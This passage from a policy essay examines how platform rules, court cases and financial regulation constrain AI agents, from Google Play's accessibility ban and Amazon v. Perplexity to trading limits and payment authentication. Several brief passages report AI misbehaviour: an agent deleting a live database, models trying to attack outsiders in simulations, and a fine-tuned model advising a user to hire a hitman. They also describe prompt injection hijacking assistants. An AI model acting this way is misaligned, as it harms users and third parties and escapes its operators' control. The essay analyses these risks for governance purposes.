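In June 2025 another group of researchers reported that the Android apps of Meta and the Russian company Yandex had been listening for signals from web browsers on the same phone. Tracking code on websites passed identifiers to the apps, which could connect a person's browsing with their account. The apps needed only internet access, which Android grants without asking the user. Meta stopped this around the time the researchers published their findings. The harm came from combining the apps' internet access with the tracking code,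 much as it does when an agent can both read a database and send email.

### The rule on apps that act by themselves

Android's AccessibilityService API is an interface for apps that help people who can't easily use a touchscreen. It lets an app read what other apps show on the screen and press their buttons. A screen reader can use it to read out a bank balance to a blind customer. Fraudsters also use it, by persuading people to install an app that then operates their banking app. For an AI agent, it is the phone's version of computer use, and it lets the agent take nearly the same actions as the phone's owner.

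Since 28 January 2026, Google's policy has explicitly barred any Google Play app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions" from using the interface. Google describes this as a clarification of existing rules. It objects to such apps because they can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person. It also exempts verified tools for people with disabilities, as long as they use their autonomy for that purpose. These three apps would all pay bills by pressing buttons in a banking app:

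| App | Who chooses the steps | Allowed on Google Play? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays €600 in rent to the same account on the first of each month | The user, in a fixed script | Probably, with a declaration, a clear notice and consent |
| Pays "whatever is due" after reading the screen | An AI model | No |
| Does the same for people who can't use their hands, as its main purpose | An AI model | Yes, if Google verifies it as a disability tool |

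Android gives the script, the general assistant and the disability tool the same access. The general assistant differs from the script in autonomy and from the disability tool in purpose. Few rules separate autonomy from access as clearly as Google Play's does. Like a payment cap, it applies whatever model the app uses.

Limiting autonomy protects against prompt injection, since a script that pays the rent won't follow instructions hidden in a message. But a script can't detect that something is wrong. If the bank moves a button in its app, the script could press the wrong one, whereas a good model would probably adapt.

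The exemption doesn't cover a voice assistant for the general public, even if it helps some users with motor impairments. Those users may have to choose between a specialised tool and a more capable assistant that isn't allowed to press buttons for them.

### Telling a script from a plan

Android can detect that an app pressed "pay", but not whether a script or a model chose the button. Google therefore has to enforce the rule mainly through review. Developers of apps that aren't disability tools must explain why they need the interface and submit a video showing what happens when a user consents and when a user refuses. Google can suspend an app or close the developer's account for deceptive or undeclared use, a severe sanction for a company that depends on the store.

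Review works less well if the planning happens outside the app. An app could send the screen's contents to its developer's server, where a model picks the next step, so the app would contain little more than code for pressing buttons. The developer could also switch from a script to a model on the server after the review. Google requires a new declaration when an app changes how it uses the interface, but it can't enforce this unless it finds out about the change.

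The wording is also somewhat ambiguous. If a user says "pay my electricity bill", a developer could argue that the user initiated the action and the app only planned and executed it. That argument would be hard to win because Google's guidance also requires automation to have a narrow and clearly understood purpose. A fixed script written by the user is a harder case if one step depends on a model, such as "if this message contains an invoice, open the bank", because the model's output determines when the script runs.

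### Apps from outside the store

Google Play's rules don't bind apps that users download from a website or another store. Android's own checks still apply, and since Android 13 users have had to find an extra setting before they can turn on the accessibility interface for many of these apps. In early 2026 Google was testing a stricter limit in Android 17. In an optional high-security mode, the system would block accessibility access for apps that don't label themselves disability tools. That would move part of the store's policy into the operating system, although Google verifies the label only for apps that go through its review.

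Google says it found more than 50 times as much malware in apps from internet sources as in apps on Google Play. The company has an interest in that comparison, but the figure is plausible because Google screens the apps in its store, while fraudsters can offer malware on their own websites without screening.

In August 2025 Google announced developer verification as its response. Certified Android phones, those sold with Google's own apps, would block apps whose developers hadn't confirmed their identity with Google. Google scheduled the first stage for September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries to follow from 2027. The check covers only the developer's identity, so a verified developer could still distribute an autonomous assistant that Google Play would reject. If that assistant stole money, verification would help the police identify the developer,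 unless the developer had used somebody else's identity.

F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, objected that the requirement could end its project, because it can't force volunteer developers to register. Google later promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps. The version it described in March 2026 included a restart and a one-day wait, to interrupt scammers who pressure their victims over the phone. A determined user can still install anything. This is good for hobbyists, but it also means that Google's rules can't stop someone from running an unrestricted agent on their own phone.

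### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Google's Android rules govern the relationship between the user and the app. But an agent usually acts inside a service owned by someone else, who may not want it there. The best-known dispute in the United States concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

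Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to send an identifier in Comet's "user-agent string", a line of text that tells a website which browser is visiting. The identifier would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

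Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the access while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon's refusal probably made the access unlawful even if Amazon's customers had agreed to it.

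The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. It held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says this was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the Act. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, and no final judgment had emerged by early December.

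Amazon has a reasonable security argument, because it can't easily protect customers from a faulty agent that it can't identify. It also complained that Comet created privacy weaknesses and made shopping on its site worse, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. But Amazon also sells advertising, which an agent may ignore. Perplexity told the appeals court that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, and the court was sympathetic, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, under which a website owner could have turned almost any tool its customers used into a hacking offence by announcing that it didn't approve.

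The panel limited its ruling to the facts in front of it, as Retail Insight Network notes. A court might rule differently on an agent that logs in from its developer's servers, without the user's browser. The ruling on hacking law also doesn't require Amazon to make its site work for Comet. Amazon can still look for technical ways to detect the assistant, though detection would be much easier if Perplexity had to identify it.

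### Chinese apps and the Doubao phone

In China, app companies blocked an agent without going to court. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, launched its Doubao phone assistant on ZTE's nubia M153 phone. ByteDance and ZTE built the assistant into the phone's system with powers that ordinary apps don't have, so it could operate other apps by reading the screen and simulating taps.

Within three days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. Other apps, including Agricultural Bank of China's, reportedly blocked the assistant too (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*). Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and its payment app Alipay also restricted it. ByteDance then limited what the assistant could do in finance, games and apps that pay users rewards (Singapore Polytechnic,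 2025, *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*).

These apps were effective enforcement points because they refused the agent even though the phone's system and the user had approved it. Amazon found it harder to block an agent, partly because a website depends more on what the browser sends, while an app can examine the phone it runs on.

The security reason is plausible, because simulated taps look much like the tools that fraudsters use to control phones. WeChat's owner, Tencent, denied targeting the phone, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Existing fraud controls may have reacted to Doubao automatically, which would be consistent with that denial. But Tencent and Alibaba also compete with ByteDance, and Lawfare describes the dispute as partly a fight over the user traffic and data that WeChat keeps to itself. If an assistant can book,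 buy and pay across every app, users could open the assistant and leave WeChat running in the background.

A source told TechNode that reports of regulators summoning ByteDance's executives were untrue (*ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone*, 2025). Eleven months later, the Chinese government sided with the app companies by making developers' consent a condition in its notice on preinstalled agents.

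### The EU's order to open Android

The European Commission, by contrast, ordered Google on 16 July 2026 to open 11 Android features to rival AI assistants. It acted under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers, to give competitors access to features the platforms use for their own services. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices.

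One of these features is screen automation. The assistant opens an app in a separate virtual window and operates it in the background, for example to order groceries. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google has so far reserved Android's version, called Computer Control, for its own services, such as Gemini. A rival app on Google Play can't use the accessibility interface to do the same thing. Google may have good security reasons for each restriction, but together the restrictions leave Gemini with an ability that competitors can't offer through the store.

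Google can require an assistant to meet privacy and security standards before it gets access to five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation. Google or an independent certifier will assess each application for access within four weeks. Applications open on 1 May 2027, and most features must be available to rivals by 1 August 2027.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the certification criteria include "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let an assistant act autonomously on what the user wants. Autonomy therefore helps an assistant qualify for screen automation in the EU, but it disqualifies an app from using the accessibility interface on Google Play. The assistant must also be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of agents. These criteria are partly requirements for the model and its developer, even though the rule's purpose is to decide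 who gets a permission.

Google's security team thinks the safeguards are too weak. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, warn that a hidden instruction could take over an assistant with deep access to the phone. They object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give any app these powers, because scammers could talk users into doing so. They also object that live access to the microphone, camera and screen isn't among the five features that need certification. Twelve outside experts signed their post. The risk of scams is real, though several of these experts work for laboratories that test or certify products and could gain business from stricter certification.

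Competition lawyers have the opposite worry. The Wolters Kluwer analysis argues that the order lets Google judge its own competitors against criteria too vague to test. Google can also suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of serious harm, but the order sets no clear standard for that evidence. In a 2025 decision on Apple's devices, the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper couldn't choose at its own discretion who benefits. The final order also requires less public reporting on Google's progress than the April draft did, which makes it harder for rivals to notice and report a problem.

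Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that an app could qualify through an outside certifier without any oversight by Google or the phone maker. According to the Wolters Kluwer analysis, however, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certifications. Both accounts could be right if Google oversees the certifiers but doesn't review each app before it gets access.

A certificate with a clear technical standard would address part of both complaints. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing published before the final order, proposed open access to ordinary app functions and certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deeper access. But nobody has yet agreed on a good test of an agent's resistance to prompt injection, so the first certificates may be better evidence of a developer's procedures than of how its assistant behaves.

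Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An appeal doesn't suspend the order unless the court decides to suspend it. Apple is in a similar dispute over access to iPhones. It says the Act would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", while the Commission says Apple asked for a blanket exemption, according to MacRumors (2026).

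### When a bank doesn't want the agent

A customer may want an AI assistant to pay an invoice in her bank's app even though the bank objects. Whether the assistant may pay it depends on which rule applies.

| Rule | Whose decision counts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play's accessibility rule | Google's | A general assistant can't use the interface, even if the customer and the bank both want it to |
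| The Ninth Circuit's ruling | The customer's, on facts like those in the Comet case | The bank probably can't rely on hacking law, but can try to block the assistant itself |
| China's phone notice | The bank's | A preinstalled agent has to stay out |
| EU order, for functions that apps offer to assistants | The customer's and the bank's | The assistant can use only the functions the bank has made available |
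| EU order, for screen automation | The customer's, with certification or a bypass | The Commission's explanation doesn't mention a veto for the bank |

The fourth arrangement allows the most precise limits. A bank could use App Functions, an existing Android system, to let assistants check a customer's balance but not make payments. The EU order opens App Functions to Google's rivals.

Screen automation could undo that choice, because an assistant that works through the screen can try any button the customer could press. The bank could still require a fingerprint for every payment, so that the assistant could fill in the form but only the customer could approve the payment.

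## Trading and payment rules that limit what software may do

A bank can refuse a payment without knowing whether a person or an agent sent it. Financial regulators began writing binding rules about such refusals long before anyone connected a language model to a bank account. Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders automatically before they reach a stock exchange. Since 2019, EU payment law has generally required a customer to approve the specific amount and payee of an online payment.

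### The Market Access Rule

Only members can send orders directly to a US stock exchange. Some brokers used to let trading firms send orders under the broker's membership without any checks, which traders called "naked access". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule.

The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject:

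- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit
- orders outside set limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders for securities that the customer isn't allowed to trade

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can delegate some legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but not the checks on credit, price and size. The SEC lets the broker set the numerical limits.

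Suppose a bug makes a fund's trading program order 50,000 shares at $40 each instead of 5,000. The broker limits the fund to 10,000 shares per order and $3 million of credit, of which the fund has already used $1.5 million.

1. The fund's program sends the order to the broker.
2. The broker's software confirms that the fund may use the account and trade this share.
3. The software compares the order with the limits and rejects it, because 50,000 shares is more than 10,000.
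4. The fund's program receives a rejection message. The order never reaches the exchange, so nobody can trade against it.

If the program then tried five orders of 10,000 shares, each would pass the size check and use another $400,000 of credit:

```
after three orders:  1.5 + 3 × 0.4 = $2.7 million   accepted
fourth order:        2.7 + 0.4     = $3.1 million   rejected
```

The fund would end up with 30,000 shares, six times as many as it wanted, but it couldn't buy more. The invoice agent's manifest has no such running total.

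### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the Market Access Rule took effect, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that this function used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function.

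When the market opened, that server filled 212 customer orders over and over. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

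Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but the limit couldn't block orders. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits. A rough calculation shows how little time they had:

```
($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second
```

At that average rate, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second. Knight also had a limit on prices, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. That morning, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

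Knight agreed to pay $12 million in October 2013, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first the SEC brought under the rule, according to its press release, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, and much less severe than investors' reaction. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and a rival, Getco, helped rescue the company, according to the Associated Press article *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013).

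The Knight case is good evidence for automatic limits, but it also shows that a legal duty to have them isn't enough. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed the annual certificate. An inspector who sent simulated orders through a copy of the router and checked whether it stopped at $2 million would have found the gap.

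Brokers can also set limits too high to be useful, and they have a commercial reason to do so because customers dislike having orders rejected. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million over controls that had failed to stop erroneous orders. The SEC found that the firm had allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. Goldman Sachs had paid $7 million the year before, after its software sent out about 16,000 mispriced options orders.

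### The EU also tests the algorithm

The EU's main law on securities trading, MiFID II, requires similar checks before each order. The details are in a technical standard called RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). RTS 6 also limits how many times a strategy can repeat. When a program reaches the limit, the system switches it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

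Unlike the US rule, RTS 6 explicitly requires a firm to test the algorithm itself, although the SEC did fault Knight for having no procedure to check new code. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, the firm must test it away from the live market to check that it "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working under stress. The firm must then launch the algorithm with limits on the number of securities, orders and exchanges. Every year, the firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. These duties apply even if the firm bought the algorithm from somebody else.

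This is harder with AI, because the algorithm can change without anyone rewriting its rules. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A firm that rents a language model would need to know when the developer updates it, whereas the US broker's $3 million limit works the same way before and after an update.

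The briefing isn't binding, but it addresses several ways of evading the rules. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer chose the price, quantity or timing, even if a trader approves each order. It also distinguishes a soft block, which a trader can dismiss, from a hard block, which a trader must not be able to avoid even by splitting the order. When software splits a large order, the firm should check the combined total as well as each part.

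Soft blocks failed at Citigroup in May 2022. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible, and the trader dismissed it. An algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries. UK regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in 2024.

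### Separate permissions to read and to pay

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has separate rules for reading a bank account and for making payments. A company that reads customers' accounts provides an "account information service" and currently only has to register, as the law firm Freshfields notes. One that sends payment orders to customers' banks provides a "payment initiation service". It needs full authorisation and may not hold the customer's money or change the amount or payee.

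The bank can enforce this distinction because each provider identifies itself with a digital certificate that lists the services it may offer. The bank's software can therefore refuse a payment order from a company that is allowed only to read account data.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent buys it as a service. The supplier's legal position would depend largely on what the agent does:

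| What the supplier's agent does | Likely position under PSD2 |
|---|---|
| Drafts a payment for a clerk to enter at the bank | No payment service |
| Reads the company's balance and transactions | Account information service: registration |
| Sends payment orders to the company's bank | Payment initiation service: authorisation |
| Holds the company's money and pays from it | Payment or e-money licence |

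The classification isn't always clear. Ashurst, another law firm, considers it unsettled whether the operator of an agent that helps initiate payments needs authorisation. Addleshaw Goddard writes that in the UK, software that only passes payment details to a merchant may not need a licence. A company that runs its own agent to pay its bills probably doesn't need one either, because it isn't providing a service to anyone else.

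### Approval for one amount and one payee

PSD2 also requires "strong customer authentication". Customers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the bank's app must also show the amount and the payee, and the customer's approval produces a code valid only for that amount and payee.

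If a clerk approves a €4,000 payment to a supplier and an agent changes the amount to €9,500, the approval code no longer matches and the bank has to refuse the payment. A general permission to "pay the bills" wouldn't produce a valid code. But one code can cover a batch of payments if it matches the total and the list of payees, so a clerk could approve 80 invoices with one fingerprint scan.

Banks can skip the approval for some small payments and for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, but the customer has to authenticate to add anyone to that list. An agent that can edit the company's own supplier list therefore couldn't add a fraudster's account to the bank's list. The bank would normally ask a person to approve the payment, though that person might do so out of habit.

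The trusted list creates a different gap, because the bank could let the agent pay a listed supplier €4,000 without asking anyone, although the manifest requires approval above €1,000. PSD2 doesn't set a spending limit, but the company can agree one with its bank.

Companies may also use an exemption for secure corporate payment systems, under which the bank doesn't need a person to approve each payment. The only limits on an agent connected through such a system might be those in its manifest and in the company's contract with the bank. EU payment law therefore protects a consumer with a shopping agent more reliably than it protects the company with the invoice agent.

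The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, points out that Parliament still has to vote and that nothing is law yet, although some reports describe the package as adopted. The regulation would apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to an Italian newswire report, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. If the EU published it in January 2027, PSD2's rules would continue to matter until at least July 2028. The Commission's original proposal would require banks to give customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing the permissions they have given to outside providers.

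### Payments by agents in 2026

Regulators have so far applied these rules to agents without creating new ones. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, says that PSD2 still governs agent payments in the EU, with no special regime for them. It expects disputes to depend on whether the customer authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and can prove it. The UK regulators' October statement on personal agents also relied on existing law.

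The rules are hard to apply when the customer isn't present. If she tells an agent to buy running shoes for under €120, she hasn't approved a shop or an exact price. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank should authenticate the customer or the authority she gave the agent. If she has to approve the final purchase, the existing rules work, but the agent does little more than fill in the form. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect new UK rules on consent and liability, according to Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*.

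It is also unclear who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Under PSD2, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer and the bank can agree on the form of that consent, as Ashurst explains. If their contract treats any order from the agent as the payer's own, the payer may have to bear the loss when a forged message causes the agent to make a payment.

Pinsent Masons reports that eBay has restricted some AI agents, while the payment processor Worldpay has changed its fraud and refund practices to accept them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant tell the customer's bank that a verified agent started a payment, as PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* describes. This helps a bank that wants separate limits for agents, but the bank can't tell from the agent's identity whether the customer wanted the purchase. Freshfields (2026) says payment companies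 need to check, among other things, whether the agent is legitimate and whether it is following the payer's instructions.

### Why regulators can enforce these limits

The United States has just over 3,000 brokerage firms, and only some of them have direct access to an exchange. Regulators can inspect these firms and withdraw their licences, which they couldn't realistically do for every company that uses trading software. Customers can't change a broker's limits by rewriting their own programs.

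Numerical limits also make violations easier to prove. A regulator can check whether an order exceeded a 10,000-share limit without deciding whether the software was autonomous. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader or client, responsible for each order. The SEC had records detailed enough to count Knight's trades and trace them to one server.

Brokers and banks also have their own money at stake. Knight would have had a strong reason to connect its $2 million limit even without the rule, but it didn't connect it. A legal duty is useful partly because firms underestimate rare failures.

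### Harm from permitted orders

A broker's limits protect the broker and its customers better than they protect the market. On 6 May 2010, a fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its selling rate at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought and resold the contracts, which raised volume and made the fund's program sell faster. US share indexes fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that loss.

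The Market Access Rule didn't exist yet, and it might not have prevented the crash if it had. Each order was ordinary, and the fund company wanted to sell. A similar problem could arise if many firms' agents used the same model and sold in response to the same news, even if every order stayed within its broker's limits. A trader can also open accounts with five brokers and get five separate credit limits.

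Exchanges can respond to the combined effect of many orders. Since 2013, US exchanges have paused trading in a share when its price moves too far from its recent average. The pause applies to everyone, so no one has to identify the cause. Payments have no close equivalent, and a bank may not notice if fifty customers' agents each pay €950 to a different account controlled by the same fraudster.

An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can also avoid banks. Whoever holds the wallet's key can send money directly to another wallet, with no bank to check the amount or payee. Some issuers of dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can freeze a wallet, but usually only after somebody reports a theft. By then, the thief may have exchanged the money for a currency that nobody can freeze.

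## The arguments for regulating permissions, models, uses or companies

Trading and payment limits work even when nobody knows what software placed an order, which makes them the best precedent for regulating what agents are permitted to do. The argument for extending this approach to agents in general has four premises:

1. Most of the harm an agent can do requires an action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message.
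2. Actions pass through points that can refuse them.
3. An inspector can test a permission, but nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights.
4. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them without limit, but the copies don't come with access to anybody's bank account.

Gardhouse and colleagues come close to this position. They fault the EU AI Act for regulating models and systems as separate objects, even though an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. They want lawmakers to rely more on the contract, tort and financial law that already governs those surroundings. But each premise has exceptions, and most rival proposals start from one of these exceptions.

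### Harm that needs no tool

A model can cause harm through text alone, such as by explaining how to make a pathogen or by persuading a customer to send her savings to a fraudster, since she makes the payment herself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for users make little sense if the model might blackmail or defraud those users, who usually can't detect such tendencies.

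Defenders of permission rules can reply that somebody still has to act on the text a model produces, and that other parties can refuse or delay that person's requests. A bank can delay a payment to a new payee, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can turn down a suspicious order. This argument works fairly well for fraud, but it is weaker for weapons, where an attacker may need only one careless supplier, and it fails for a chatbot that encourages someone to harm themselves. A rule against these harms has to cover the model or the filters around it.

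The text an agent produces can also create legal obligations. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) describes how Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger misleading information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and rejected its attempt to treat the chatbot as a separate agent. The chatbot cost the airline money even though it had no payment tool, so a manifest that listed only tools would have made it look harmless.

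### Who can refuse an action

The second premise has support from computer science. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that client-server software already constrains agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. The agent's program (the client) can only send requests, which the computer that holds the data or money (the server) can accept or reject. A bank's server can therefore block an agent's withdrawal before it happens, whereas a clerk with a key to the safe can take the cash and face the consequences later.

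But a server enforces only the limits its owner has set. An agent was able to delete a live database in PocketOS's hosting account because its token allowed it. A law can require the owner to set limits, but the EU AI Act mostly doesn't apply to the companies that would have to set them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that firms that make or maintain agents' tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act leaves much of their role to contracts.

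This is part of what they call the "many-hands problem". If the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, the fault could lie with the model, the software around it, the connection to the bank or the company's own settings. Each firm sees only its own part. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to design human oversight measures but, on their reading, doesn't clearly require deployers to use them.

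General-purpose tools weaken the second premise further, because an agent that can use a whole computer can reach thousands of servers, some of which accept almost any request.

### Measuring agency inside the model

Developers can't reliably predict what a model will do from how they trained it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure code. The model learned to write such code, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on software that makes decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale.

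Testing a permission is much easier than testing a model, but it shows only what the agent can't do. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, models with the same access tried to attack outsiders in anywhere from 0% to 60% of runs.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure the model's inner workings after all. They define agency differently from Safin and Balta, as a property of the system separate from its intelligence, with three dimensions:

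- preference rigidity, or how consistently it keeps the same preferences across tasks
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking for clarification
- goal persistence, or how hard it keeps trying when something blocks it

They propose an "agency slider" for each one. While a model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. A small program called a probe, trained on examples of persistent and less persistent behaviour, would read a score from one of these lists. A second probe would supply a direction in which to push the numbers:

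```
h  ←  h + α × v
```

Here h is the list of numbers, v is the direction and α is the size of the shift. The software would adjust α until the score matched the slider's target, which lies between −1 and 1. An α of 1 would shift the underlying reading by one standard deviation, so lowering it by one and a half standard deviations would take an α of about −1.5. Other researchers have used a similar method to change a chatbot's estimate of its user's age or education.

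With a standard scale, regulators could require tests before deployment, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a maximum level. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it finishes its work reliably.

The proposal is attractive for agents that control a whole computer, where a list of tools gives little information about what they can do. But Boddy and Joseph haven't tested it, and they present the link between the probes and real behaviour as a hypothesis. A low score might also create new problems, since an agent with weak preferences might be easier to redirect with a forged invoice. An agent with very little independence can still make a €9,500 mistake if its manifest allows one. The sliders work only if whoever runs the model leaves them on.

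### Open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight agent at home can leave out the sliders, the manifest and every approval prompt. Supporters of rules on models can therefore use the fourth premise in their own favor and argue that a regulator has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

The bank's limits would still apply to an unrestricted agent. Such limits work well for payments but poorly for hacking, because an attacker can look for a server that has none. The danger an unrestricted agent poses therefore depends on how well its targets defend themselves.

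Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion from an opposing starting point. They admit that they would have no very good answer if many models behind the frontier became dangerous. Strict limits on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close international cooperation. They most confidently endorse spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient, which in practice means better refusal points.

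Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check that the model is registered. When Hadfield wrote, open-weight models seemed too small to count as frontier models. The best of them are now only months behind the frontier, so that reason for waiting is weaker.

### Rules on uses

The main appeal of regulating uses is that a law against fraud, for example, applies to home users whatever model or manifest they have. *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) argues that hard guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible to get. It proposes guardrails around the technology's use and consequences, through legislation and companies' own monitoring. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that apply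 AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to manage the risks alone.

Use rules concern the purpose of an action, while permission rules concern the action itself. A use rule might require the company with the invoice agent to assess the risks of automated payments, but still let it remove the €10,000 cap.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use rules can burden far more people than model rules do. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs or services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Such paperwork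 could stop firms from experimenting with AI, and most of the economic benefit of a new technology tends to come from many businesses adopting it.

Lawmakers also have to predict how AI will be used and sort those uses into categories. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which didn't clearly fit any one of the AI Act's risk categories.

These objections are much weaker against a payment cap, because enforcing one only requires comparing two numbers. But a cap can't detect that an agent rejects job applicants because of their age. That harm comes from how the agent decides, so addressing it requires a rule on use.

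### Agents inside the developer's own company

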